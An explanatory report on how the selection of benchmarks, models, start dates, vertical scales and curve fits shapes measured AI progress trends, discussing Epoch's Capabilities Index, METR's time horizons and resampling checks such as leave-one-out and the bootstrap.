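# How the choice of benchmarks, models and dates shapes measured trends in AI progress

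## How a composite trend is built and where choices enter

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as grade-school arithmetic problems or bugs from real software projects, with a rule for scoring them. An AI model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. A composite index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Analysts plot that number against the models' release dates, fit a line, and use its slope as the rate of AI progress.

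The steepness of a composite trend depends on how good the models are, but also on which benchmarks and models analysts include, where they start the series and what kind of line they fit to the points. Different choices can give noticeably different rates of progress over the same few years. This report refers often to two measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a composite index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. The time horizon, from the AI testing organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), is based on one large collection of tasks and expresses ability as a length of time.

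### Why one benchmark cannot show a long trend

Models of different ability can all score 0% on a benchmark that is too hard for them, or 100% on one that is too easy. Epoch AI explains that scores therefore separate models only in the middle of the range, which models now pass through quickly. It estimates that benchmarks usually take one to three years to reach saturation, the point at which the best models score too close to the maximum to tell apart.

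The scores below come from an Epoch dataset that runs to September 2025. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, OTIS Mock AIME contains competition math problems, and FrontierMath contains extremely difficult math problems. A dash means the dataset has no score.

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B (February 2023) | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – |
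| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3, high setting (April 2025) | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5, high setting (August 2025) | – | 91% | 27% |

Models had little room left to improve on GSM8K after GPT-4, and they made almost no progress on FrontierMath before the end of 2024, so a trend based on only one of these benchmarks would miss progress that the other can measure.

The overlaps in the table make it possible to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. GPT-4 has scores on both GSM8K and the mock AIME, so its results show how much harder the mock AIME is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet links the mock AIME to FrontierMath in the same way. With enough such links, LLaMA-65B and GPT-5 can be placed on one scale, although they share no benchmark in the table.

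### The equation behind the ECI

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned this linking into a statistical model, and the ECI uses the same equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here m is an AI model and b is a benchmark. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores climb as capability passes difficulty. This slope is different from the slope of a trend line. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the bracket is zero and the predicted score is 50%.

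Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above both. On ARC-AGI, multiplying the slope by that gap gives 0.21 × 4.6, or about 0.97, which the logistic function converts to an expected score of 72%. The same model's expected score on WeirdML is 59%. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. Steep benchmarks are good at ranking closely matched models, but they saturate sooner.

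Capability, difficulty and benchmark slope can't be observed directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together by finding the values that brought predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. They used ordinary least squares with a mild penalty on extreme values. The equation contains no release dates or information about computing power, so if estimated capability rises in a straight line over time, that trend was not built into the method.

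Their dataset held 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. They dropped any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, since such a model does little to link the others. Even so, a full grid would have 6,802 scores, so about four in five were missing and the equation had to link models and benchmarks without them. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests under consistent conditions, and the rest came from outside sources, which often gave different models different prompts and supporting software. The main analysis starts in 2023 because earlier data are sparse.

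The model's boldest assumption is that capability is a single number, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't. In their results, Anthropic's Claude models tend to beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and to fall short on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the opposite. Because models have uneven skills, the choice of benchmarks can shape the trend. If capability were a single number, any well-connected set of benchmarks would recover the same line, apart from noise and units.

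Two easily confused scales are in use. The 2025 paper uses "capability units", with zero set at the difficulty of an old benchmark, WinoGrande. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June 2024 version) scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The published ECI stretches and shifts the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A gap of 0.84 capability units therefore corresponds to 20 ECI points, or roughly 24 points per unit. The conversion is only approximate because the published index now uses different data and a different fitting method. Both scales are arbitrary, and according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a slope in ECI points is meaningful only in comparison with other slopes.

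Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models in the published index. Epoch refits them all together as results arrive, so a model's score can change without anyone retesting it. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in the autumn 2025 dataset and 147 in Epoch AI's 2026 table, after changes to both the data and the method. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, so one that scored above 90% on nearly every test could not appear until harder tests were added.

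### METR's time horizon

The ECI infers how hard a benchmark is from how AI models do on it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, took difficulty from people instead. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, which take a skilled professional anywhere from a second to 30 hours. For most of them METR timed people doing the work, and researchers estimated the rest. AI models then attempted each task about eight times, and for every model the team fitted this curve:

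probability of success = σ(β (log t* − log t))

The variable t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The quantity t* is the 50% time horizon. When a task is that long, the bracket is zero, so the model should succeed half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. With a factor of five, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetric, on 20% of ten-hour tasks.

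The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI system can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that succeeding "half the time" is an average over tasks with different success rates. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of a little over two hours always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

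Human time is easier to picture than a point on an abstract scale, but it depends on who does the task. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Switching from one group to the other could therefore change every time horizon substantially. The growth rate would stay the same only if the ratio between the two groups' times were the same at every task length.

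METR's task suite also has a ceiling. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, the revised suite METR released in January 2026, only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its tracker that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Epoch now lists METR's time horizons among the ECI's inputs, so the two measures are no longer fully independent checks on each other, though the effect is probably small because the index includes 59 benchmarks.

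### Slope, doubling time and confidence interval

The slope of a trend is how much the measure rises per unit of time. Ho and colleagues found a slope of 0.55 capability units a year for record-setting models. A doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double when it grows by a constant percentage. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for the 50% horizon, or growth by a factor of about 3.4 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Such an interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples, provided that its assumptions hold.

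Intervals around single models are much wider. METR (2026) puts the error on a model's horizon at roughly a factor of two in each direction. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than the individual values because the errors are correlated across models. An unusually easy batch of tasks, for example, raises every model's measured horizon.

That argument gives reason to trust the slope despite chance in which tasks were sampled, but less reason if the tasks come from a different source. METR's revision of its task suite gives a fair indication of how much the source can matter. The revision cut the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The new doubling time is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is only weak reassurance.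 As METR notes, the interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of theirs. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it calls the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

Epoch reports a 90% credible interval for ECI scores, the range that contains a model's score with 90% probability given the data and the equation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition, and the other models' uncertainty is relative to those two. The interval for GPT-4 (March 2023) is 121 to 130. That is wide compared with the gap of about 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and early points like this one have a lot of leverage over the slope.

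### The choices in every trend line

Anyone who draws such a line has to settle five things, whether or not they write them down:

- Benchmarks: which tests go in and how much each one weighs. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight.
- Models: every release, or only the frontier envelope, meaning models that beat all earlier ones when they came out.
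- Dates: where the series begins and ends. METR's doubling time is 196 days counting from 2019, 131 from 2023 and 89 from 2024.
- Vertical scale: percentages, index points, hours or the logarithm of hours. Steady growth on one of these can look explosive on another.
- Curve: one straight line, a line that bends, or two lines joined at a breakpoint, which is what Ho and colleagues used when they found a possible acceleration in 2024.

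A specification is one complete set of choices. Most published charts show a single specification, with a confidence interval that does not account for the other four or five hundred that someone might have chosen.

Benchmark selection is the least visible of these choices because much of it happens before any analysis starts. Epoch AI aims for benchmarks that are "diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated, and widely used". These preferences are sensible, since a saturated test can't rank the newest models and a test that nobody uses supplies no overlap. But they also favour subjects in which leading models still fail at the time of collection, and tests that AI developers know well and may train towards. Scores must fit on a scale from 0 to 1, which excludes leaderboards such as WebDev Arena that use chess-style ratings. Epoch says it began its in-house testing with GPQA Diamond, a set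 of hard science questions, and MATH Level 5 partly because they were easy to run. Ho and colleagues suspect that the collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They checked the fit by refitting it on random subsets of the benchmarks, but subsets of a lopsided collection will tend to be lopsided too.

Benchmark makers also choose which questions to include. Kwa and colleagues observe that the makers of HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, both of which are used in the ECI, removed questions that the best models at the time could answer. Scores on a benchmark filtered this way start low. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because so few models have done well on them yet.

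Epoch added older, easier benchmarks such as GSM8K and MMLU to place weaker models, and took those scores from developers' own reports, which may show models at their best. Epoch also uses its own tests and independent leaderboards, but most of them cover newer and harder material, so the early years of the index depend more on the scores developers chose to publish. It is hard to say whether this makes the trend steeper or shallower. Uneven inflation across developers would shift the models' positions. If every developer inflated its scores on an old benchmark equally, the fit would mostly underestimate the benchmark's difficulty and leave the models' positions unchanged.

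## How the same progress can look linear, exponential or stalled

Suppose the capability of AI models rises by 1 unit a year, from 0 in year 0 to 6 in year 6. Researchers test each year's model on an easy benchmark (difficulty 1), a medium one (difficulty 3) and a hard one (difficulty 5). All three have a slope of 2, so by the ECI's equation a model of capability C scores σ(2(C − D)) on a benchmark of difficulty D.

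| Year (and capability) | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.25% | 0.005% | 4% |
| 1 | 50% | 1.8% | 0.03% | 17% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 0.25% | 33% |
| 3 | 98% | 50% | 1.8% | 50% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88% | 12% | 67% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 98% | 50% | 83% |
| 6 | 99.995% | 99.8% | 88% | 96% |

Someone who followed only the easy benchmark would see scores of 88%, 98% and 99.8% in years 2 to 4 and might conclude that progress had stalled. On the hard benchmark, scores of 0.03%, 0.25%, 1.8% and 12% in years 1 to 4 look like exponential growth, about sevenfold a year. The average of all three benchmarks rises by 13 to 17 points every year, which is close to a straight line.

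All of these patterns come from the logistic curve. With a slope of 2, each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by e², or about 7.4. When scores are tiny, the odds and the score are nearly equal, so the score also grows about sevenfold. When scores are close to 100%, the error rate shrinks about sevenfold. On the easy benchmark, errors fall from 12% to 1.8% to 0.25% in years 2 to 4, so a chart of errors would show rapid progress in years when a chart of scores looks flat.

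The average is nearly straight only because the three difficulties are evenly spaced. If the medium benchmark had a difficulty of 1.5 instead of 3, the yearly averages would be 6%, 26%, 54%, 65%, 70%, 83% and 96%. Progress would seem to be fast at first, slow down in year 4 and then speed up again, although the models are the same.

The same thing can happen within a single benchmark, because its score is an average over questions. A forum essay, *A benchmark is a sensor*, notes that a test whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to differences in ability near that level but barely detects them elsewhere. Another, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, adds that similar questions may all depend on one skill the model lacks. A 20-point jump on FrontierMath's 300 problems means 60 more problems solved, but the score alone can't show whether the model got better at mathematics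 in general or learned one trick that solved all 60.

### What a latent scale fixes

The ECI is a latent scale, one that analysts infer from scores instead of measuring directly. If the difficulty and slope of a benchmark are known, the equation can be run backwards to get capability from a score p:

C = D + (1/α) ln(p / (1 − p))

In year 4, the easy and hard benchmarks give the same estimate of the model's capability, even though progress seemed to have stalled on the easy one and to be exponential on the hard one. The model scores 99.75% on the easy benchmark, which is odds of about 403 to 1. The natural logarithm of those odds is 6, and dividing by the slope of 2 puts the model 3 units above the benchmark's difficulty of 1, so its capability is 4. On the hard benchmark, the model scores 11.9%. The logarithm of the odds is −2, which puts the model 1 unit below the difficulty of 5 and also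 gives a capability of 4.

A single model's real scores can differ just as widely across benchmarks. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 mini (medium setting) has an ECI of about 142. It scores 78% on the OTIS Mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath. Both scores are compatible with that ECI because FrontierMath has a much higher difficulty rating in the index.

If there is only one kind of ability, the choice of benchmarks shouldn't matter. Researchers who design exams for people use this idea to check whether a test measures a single ability. *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017), a study of a science test for students, describes estimating each question's difficulty from the whole test and again from part of it, then plotting one set of estimates against the other. If the test measures a single ability, the points should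 fall near a line with slope one and intercept zero. On a shortened version of that test, a model with two abilities fitted no better overall than a model with one.

Capability estimates are still imprecise on saturated benchmarks. If the easy benchmark had 200 questions, the year-4 model would miss half a question on average. Its estimated capability would be about 3.3 if it missed two questions, about 3.6 if it missed one, and infinite if it missed none. Epoch AI replaces scores below 0.1% or above 99.9% with those limits before fitting, which prevents infinite estimates but doesn't recover the lost precision. That requires benchmarks on which the model gets a fair number of questions right and a fair number wrong.

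### When there are two abilities

Now suppose that coding is a separate ability. Until year 3, coding and everything else both improve by 1 unit a year. After that, coding improves by 2 units a year and the rest carries on at 1. If a share w of the benchmarks test coding, and all benchmarks count equally, the index is a weighted average:

index = w × coding + (1 − w) × everything else

Before year 3, the average rises by 1 a year. Afterwards it rises by 2w + (1 − w), or 1 + w, where w is the share of benchmarks in coding. The slope ratio (the new slope divided by the old one) is therefore also 1 + w. With the same models and dates, progress appears to speed up by a factor of 1.25 if a quarter of the benchmarks are in coding, and by 1.75 if three quarters are. Both figures correctly describe an average of the two abilities, but it would be misleading to present either as the acceleration of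 AI in general.

The latent scale can't fix this, because there is no single capability for it to recover. By year 6, coding has reached 9 and everything else has reached 6, so an index with w = 0.25 puts the model at 6.75. At that level, the predicted score on any benchmark of difficulty 7 is 38%, but the real scores would be 98% on a coding benchmark and 12% on a non-coding one.

Errors this large would be easy to spot, but milder ones can go unnoticed when the overall fit looks good. Ho and colleagues found that, on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, their single capability number explained on average 71% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.71). This is good evidence that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but weaker evidence about acceleration, because two abilities that both rise over time will be strongly correlated even if only one speeds up.

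The 1 + w rule assumes that every benchmark has the same slope, that every model takes every benchmark, and that a given gap between predicted and implied capability matters equally at any score. Real indices depart from all three assumptions.

- Slopes: steeper benchmarks count for more. Liao, Bolt and Kim (2024), in *Curvilinearity in the Reference Composite and Practical Implications for Measurement*, explain that fitting one ability to data with two usually gives a weighted average, with weights that depend on how sharply each question separates strong from weak test-takers. In a least-squares fit like that of Ho and colleagues, doubling a benchmark's slope gives it roughly four times the pull on a model with middling scores. If a quarter of the benchmarks test coding and they are twice as steep as the others, coding's effective share is about 57%, and the apparent acceleration is 1.57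 instead of 1.25.
- Coverage: if developers test their newer models mostly on coding, w is larger for those models than for older ones. Some of the rise in the index then comes from the change in testing.
- Position: in a least-squares fit to raw scores, a benchmark on which a model scores 50% has about 28 times the pull of an equally steep one on which it scores 95%. Epoch's newer method narrows this gap by expecting less noise near 0% and 100%, but saturated benchmarks still lose influence. The effective mix can therefore change while the list of benchmarks stays the same.

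The mix can also change along the scale if harder benchmarks test different abilities. Liao and colleagues found a clear case in a reading test for American children in kindergarten and first grade, with answers from more than 75,000 pupils. The easiest of its 20 questions asked children to name letters and depended on one ability. The hardest asked them to decode words or fill in blanks and depended on another, and most of those in between depended on both. On a single scale fitted to such a test, low scores mostly reflect knowledge of letters and high scores mostly reflect decoding. Earlier work they discuss found that a changing mix can also spread scores further apart than a constant mix would.

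An AI index would have the same problem if its easy benchmarks tested general knowledge and its hard ones tested coding. Suppose coding had always improved by 2 units a year and knowledge by 1. With equal slopes, the index's growth would rise from about 1 unit a year towards 2 as the knowledge tests became too easy for the models, even though neither ability had started improving faster.

A fit that lets benchmark slopes vary, as the ECI's does, can also attribute the faster rise in coding scores to steeper coding benchmarks, which would make the index straighter. Only models with informative scores on both kinds of test help distinguish between these explanations, and there may be few of them. In practice, subjects do progress at different rates, and according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, its separate indices for software engineering and mathematics show how the choice of benchmarks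 influences scores.

### Splitting one benchmark into two

The share w depends on how people divide tasks into benchmarks, which is often arbitrary. For example, if an index averages two general benchmarks that each imply a capability of 4 and one coding benchmark that implies 7, the result is 5. If the coding benchmark's makers publish it as two halves of similar difficulty, each half also implies about 7, and the average rises to 5.5 with the same questions and models. Coding's share has gone from a third to a half, which in the earlier example would raise the apparent acceleration from 1.33 to 1.5.

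Splitting a benchmark into two equivalent halves doubles its weight in the fit, because least squares adds up a squared error for every score. The whole benchmark contributes one term, (s − σ(α(C − D)))², where s is the real score, and the two halves contribute that term twice.

Splitting one benchmark has little effect on w in a large index. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes a version of the ECI with 41 benchmarks. If ten of them tested coding, w would be 0.24, and splitting one would raise it to only 0.26. Splitting all ten would raise it to 0.39. The same effect can occur when different teams independently build similar tests. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend could amount to about three data points.

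Ho and colleagues recommend fitting individual questions instead of benchmark averages when the data are available. That would remove the effect of splitting a benchmark, since the questions stay the same. But it would also give large benchmarks more weight. MMLU has about 16,000 questions and FrontierMath has 300, so with equal weight per question MMLU would count for about 53 times as much. Epoch's newer method estimates how noisy each benchmark is, which may offset part of the extra weight a benchmark gains from being split, if each half is noisier than the whole. It wouldn't help much when both halves favour the same models for the same reason. Anyone building an index has to decide how much each subject should matter, and weighting benchmarks or questions equally makes that decision implicitly.

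### The vertical scale is also a choice

Even with one ability and perfect data, the shape of a trend depends on its units. In the first example, C rises in a straight line from 0 to 6. Another analyst could report exp(C), which is e raised to the power C, and get an exponential trend for the same models, with values of 1, 2.7, 7.4, 20, 55, 148 and 403. The models would stay in the same order, and the equation could be rewritten in terms of exp(C) to predict exactly the same scores. If the analyst reported the square root of C instead, progress would appear to slow.

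The ECI and METR's time horizon differ in roughly this way. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's horizons and found a close relationship (an R² of 0.85):

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula converts these scores into time horizons of about four minutes and three hours, a 48-fold increase. Epoch AI noted when it launched the ECI that a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. A steady rise in the ECI and an exponential rise in the time horizon can therefore describe the same progress.

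Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that neither chart shows the true shape of progress. Saying that progress is accelerating requires an interval scale, on which equal steps mean equal amounts, as in degrees Celsius. Saying that capability has doubled requires a ratio scale, which also has a true zero, as in kelvins. Lewis thinks benchmarks mostly show which AI model is better, and that estimates of how much better come from the assumptions of the statistical model.

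The ECI's key assumption is that scores rise with capability along a logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% then takes 1 unit of capability, and going from 88% to 98% takes almost 2. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which the second improvement would be less than half as large as the first. In cross-validation, which tests a fit on scores held back from it, the two versions did about equally well, with an R² of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the line. So the data don't determine how far apart two models are, especially when their scores are near 0% or 100%.

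Lewis considers the choice between such curves a fairly minor issue, because the broad trend looks similar with any of them. He worries more about the assumption that one curve, shifted and stretched to suit, fits every benchmark. Without that assumption, analysts could still rank the models but could no longer measure the gaps between them.

Hours mean something outside the statistical model, and *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* counts METR's time horizon among the few measures with natural units. Lewis replies that natural units of time aren't necessarily natural units of ability. He gives 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the update from one to the other would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the horizon grows exponentially partly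 because the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them.

This is a good reason not to read a doubled horizon as doubled intelligence. It matters less to someone who wants to know how long a job they could hand over, because they are interested in the hours themselves. They would still have to choose whether to fit trends to hours or to their logarithm. A commenter on Lewis's essay defends the exponential reading of the ECI on different grounds, arguing that linear progress on such a scale is exponential improvement. This is true of the odds of answering correctly, but the exponential rate differs between benchmarks because their slopes differ. A gain of 10 ECI points multiplies the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

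Epoch responds to worries about units by agreeing that the things people care about need not change linearly with ECI points, but maintains that a change in slope on the same scale still indicates faster or slower progress.

Shifting the scale doesn't change the slopes before and after a break, and stretching it multiplies both by the same number, so the ratio between them stays the same. At a sudden break, the ratio also stays the same under a smooth, nonlinear transformation. If C reaches 3 and its growth jumps from 1 to 2 units a year, the growth of exp(C) jumps at that moment from about 20 to 40 a year, which is still a doubling. Comparing average growth over long periods is much less reliable. If C grows steadily by 1 unit a year, exp(C) rises about 20 times as much in years 3 to 6 as in years 0 to 3.

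Epoch's reply also requires the scale to stay the same across the break, and Lewis doubts that it did in 2024, when the ECI's growth seems to have accelerated. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are tasks that suited these models. He calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, or about twice as steep if the fit doesn't penalise extreme values. A shift in what the index measures could produce both the steeper slopes and the apparent acceleration.

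Lewis says this evidence is far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really be steeper, in which case the equation is right to allow for it. Older benchmarks may also look shallow because most of the models in the data are recent and score near the top of them. A large, unchanging set of tests, run on models released before and after the break, would help to separate these explanations, but few benchmarks stay informative long enough to be part of such a set.

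## Dropping benchmarks and refitting the trend

Analysts can test how much a trend depends on the choice of benchmarks by removing some of the scores they have and fitting the trend again. If the slope hardly changes, it doesn't depend much on which benchmarks were in the collection.

### Three ways to refit a trend

Suppose an index averages five benchmarks. Scores rise by 0.4 units a year on benchmark A, 0.5 on B and C, 0.6 on D and 1.0 on E. The index rises by the average, 0.6 units a year.

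A leave-one-out check removes one benchmark, recalculates the slope, puts the benchmark back and moves on to the next.

| Benchmark left out | Slope from the other four |
|---|---|
| A | 0.65 |
| B | 0.625 |
| C | 0.625 |
| D | 0.60 |
| E | 0.50 |

This check shows whether the result depends heavily on any single benchmark, and which one. Here it depends on E, and dropping E makes progress look a sixth slower. In an index like the ECI, each refit must also re-estimate every model's capability and every remaining benchmark's difficulty and slope, because the dropped benchmark may have linked models that have few other benchmarks in common.

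Leave-one-out checks can make a trend look more robust than it is when benchmarks resemble each other. If the index also had a near-copy of E, removing E alone would lower the slope only from 0.67 to 0.60, while removing both would lower it to 0.50. Epoch AI lists several sets of related benchmarks in the published ECI: four FrontierMath entries (two groups of problems, each in an old and a corrected version), two versions of ARC-AGI and two of OSWorld, a test of computer use. Removing each set as a whole would be more informative.

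Random subsampling removes several benchmarks at once, many times over. There are ten ways to keep three of the five benchmarks in the example, and they give slopes from 0.47 to 0.70. This shows how far the answer moves when several influential benchmarks happen to go missing together, but the size of the movement depends on how many benchmarks each refit leaves out. For a simple average, the relationship is:

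spread across subsets ÷ spread across new collections = √((1 − f) / f)

If the share of benchmarks kept in each refit, f, is 50%, the refitted trends vary as much as trends fitted to new collections of the original size from the same source would. At 80% they vary only half as much, and at 90% only a third as much. A trend can therefore look robust simply because each refit dropped very few benchmarks.

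The bootstrap avoids this problem by keeping the collection at its original size. It draws five benchmarks from the five with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. One draw might be B, D, D, E, E, with a slope of 0.74, and another A, A, B, C, D, with a slope of 0.48. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the slopes form an approximate 95% interval. The interval estimates how much the slope would vary if someone collected another five benchmarks in the same way.

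A bootstrap interval depends on what the analyst redraws. The job-search company Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) uses simulations to compare five resampling strategies for the common case in which a model answers each question several times. It recommends redrawing the questions and keeping all the runs of each chosen question together. Repeated runs of the same question show how consistent the model is, but not how it would do on a different question.

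### Random subsets of the ECI's benchmarks

Ho and colleagues tested their trend by dropping some of the benchmarks at random, refitting the equation and measuring the yearly gain in capability. They did this 100 times. The median slope was 0.54 capability units a year, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis, and the 95% interval was 0.43 to 0.64.

The close match between 0.54 and 0.55 is weak evidence that the slope is right, because random subsets resemble the full collection on average and their slopes should centre near the full slope even if it is wrong. The interval is more informative, but its width depends on how many benchmarks were dropped, and Ho and colleagues say only that they dropped "some fraction". If they dropped half, the interval is about right for a new collection of the same size. If they dropped a fifth, the interval for a new collection would be twice as wide, at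 about 0.32 to 0.74, by the rule for simple averages. The ECI isn't a simple average, so this is only a rough guide. With 100 refits, the ends of the interval also depend on only a few extreme results.

The main analysis has its own 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. It is about as wide, but it appears to measure how far the record-setting models scatter around the trend line when their capability scores are taken as given. An interval that allowed for both kinds of error would be wider, about 0.40 to 0.70 if the errors were independent.

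These results make it unlikely that the average slope depends on a few lucky choices of benchmarks from the collection. They are weaker evidence about the apparent acceleration in 2024. Ho and colleagues didn't report how the slope ratio varied across subsets. The ratio would probably vary more than the average slope, because each of its two slopes comes from only part of the data.

Nobody appears to have published a true leave-one-out check for the ECI, which would report the slope after removing each benchmark in turn. Ho and colleagues have made their code public and report that a fit takes several seconds at most, so refitting without each of the 38 benchmarks would take a few minutes. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch said it planned to let users choose a subset of benchmarks, which would allow outsiders to run the check on the published index.

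The closest example is in Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic built its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To get error bars for each model, it refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. If the index behaved like a simple average, these error bars would be about half as wide as those from drawing new sets of benchmarks of the same size. Even so, the error bars for Mythos Preview are large, because few of the benchmarks are hard enough to place it precisely.

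Anthropic also removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models, and says that this confirmed the "relative stability" of the slope ratio. It concludes more cautiously that the size of the upward bend varied significantly when it changed the data and methods. Both statements can be true if the bend always appeared but its size changed a lot. Anthropic gives no figures for the removal tests, so readers can't tell how much of the change came from the choice of benchmarks, which it calls its greatest uncertainty. It says a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

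### Changing the anchor and the required overlap

The ECI's units are arbitrary because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every benchmark slope gives the same predicted scores. Ho and colleagues anchored the scale to WinoGrande by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

Changing the anchor can therefore make the trend steeper or shallower even though the models stay the same. Suppose another benchmark has a slope of 2 on the WinoGrande scale. Making it the anchor, with its slope set to 1, would double every gap between models and turn a trend of 0.55 units a year into 1.1. Results from different anchors are comparable only after they are converted to the same units. Any remaining difference should come only from the fit's mild penalty on extreme values, which depends on the units.

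When Ho and colleagues tried other anchors, the estimated capabilities and difficulties usually changed very little. They show this in a chart but don't give refitted slopes. This suggests that the penalty isn't distorting the scale much, but it provides little evidence about the choice of benchmarks, since every version used the same scores.

The published ECI fixes the scores of two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, 20 points apart. The models came out about 14 months apart, so the index rises between them at roughly 17 or 18 points a year whichever benchmarks it includes. Dropping benchmarks can still change the slope before and after that period, and the scores of other models within it. For the published index, it would therefore make more sense to check how much the slope ratio changes. Epoch AI similarly warns that its separate indices for mathematics and software engineering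 can't show which subject has progressed faster in the long run, because their scaling makes them all rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

Ho and colleagues also varied the minimum number of benchmarks per model. When they lowered it from four, most capability estimates stayed similar, but more models landed far above or below the expected level. This is unsurprising, because a single odd score has a lot of influence on the estimate for a model with only three. They again show the results in charts and don't report a new slope for the trend. A few outliers could have a disproportionate effect on the slope for record-setting models, since one model with an inflated score can set a false record and keep later models from counting as record-setters.

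### METR's bootstrap

METR calculates its time horizon from about 230 tasks, not from a set of benchmarks that could be dropped. The tasks fall into about 80 families, each containing between one and 20 similar tasks. A model that can do one task in a family is likely to do the others, so 20 tasks from one family provide less information than 20 unrelated tasks.

METR deals with this in two ways. It gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of the size of its family. In a family of 16, each task gets a weight of a quarter, and the whole family counts four times as much as a task with no relatives, instead of 16 times as much. METR also redraws the data at three levels when it runs its bootstrap:

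1. It draws task families with replacement. With 80 families, each redraw contains about 63% of them at least once.
2. Within each chosen family, it draws tasks with replacement.
3. Within each chosen task, it draws from the model's attempts.

METR then recalculates the weights, fits the success curve again and reads off the time horizon. Redrawing only the attempts would show how much luck affected the model's runs on these particular tasks. Redrawing task families and tasks as well shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite. METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of the choice of curve, and it accounts for the factor-of-two margins around individual horizons.

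Errors that all the models share largely cancel out of the growth rate, so these margins don't translate directly into uncertainty about the trend. METR bootstraps each model separately, so its results can't show how much of the error is shared. To estimate the uncertainty in the growth rate, analysts have to use the same redrawn tasks for every model and refit the trend after each redraw.

METR has also refitted its curves with one task family left out at a time, to test how well alternative success curves predicted results on the missing family. It reports the prediction errors but not the trend without each family.

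### Removing the public tasks

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so they could have ended up in the training data of AI models. METR checked whether this mattered by recalculating the time horizons without them. This removed tasks from all three parts of the suite: one of 66 in SWAA (very short software tasks), 28 of 157 in HCAST (METR's main collection of longer tasks), and all five in RE-Bench (research engineering in machine learning).

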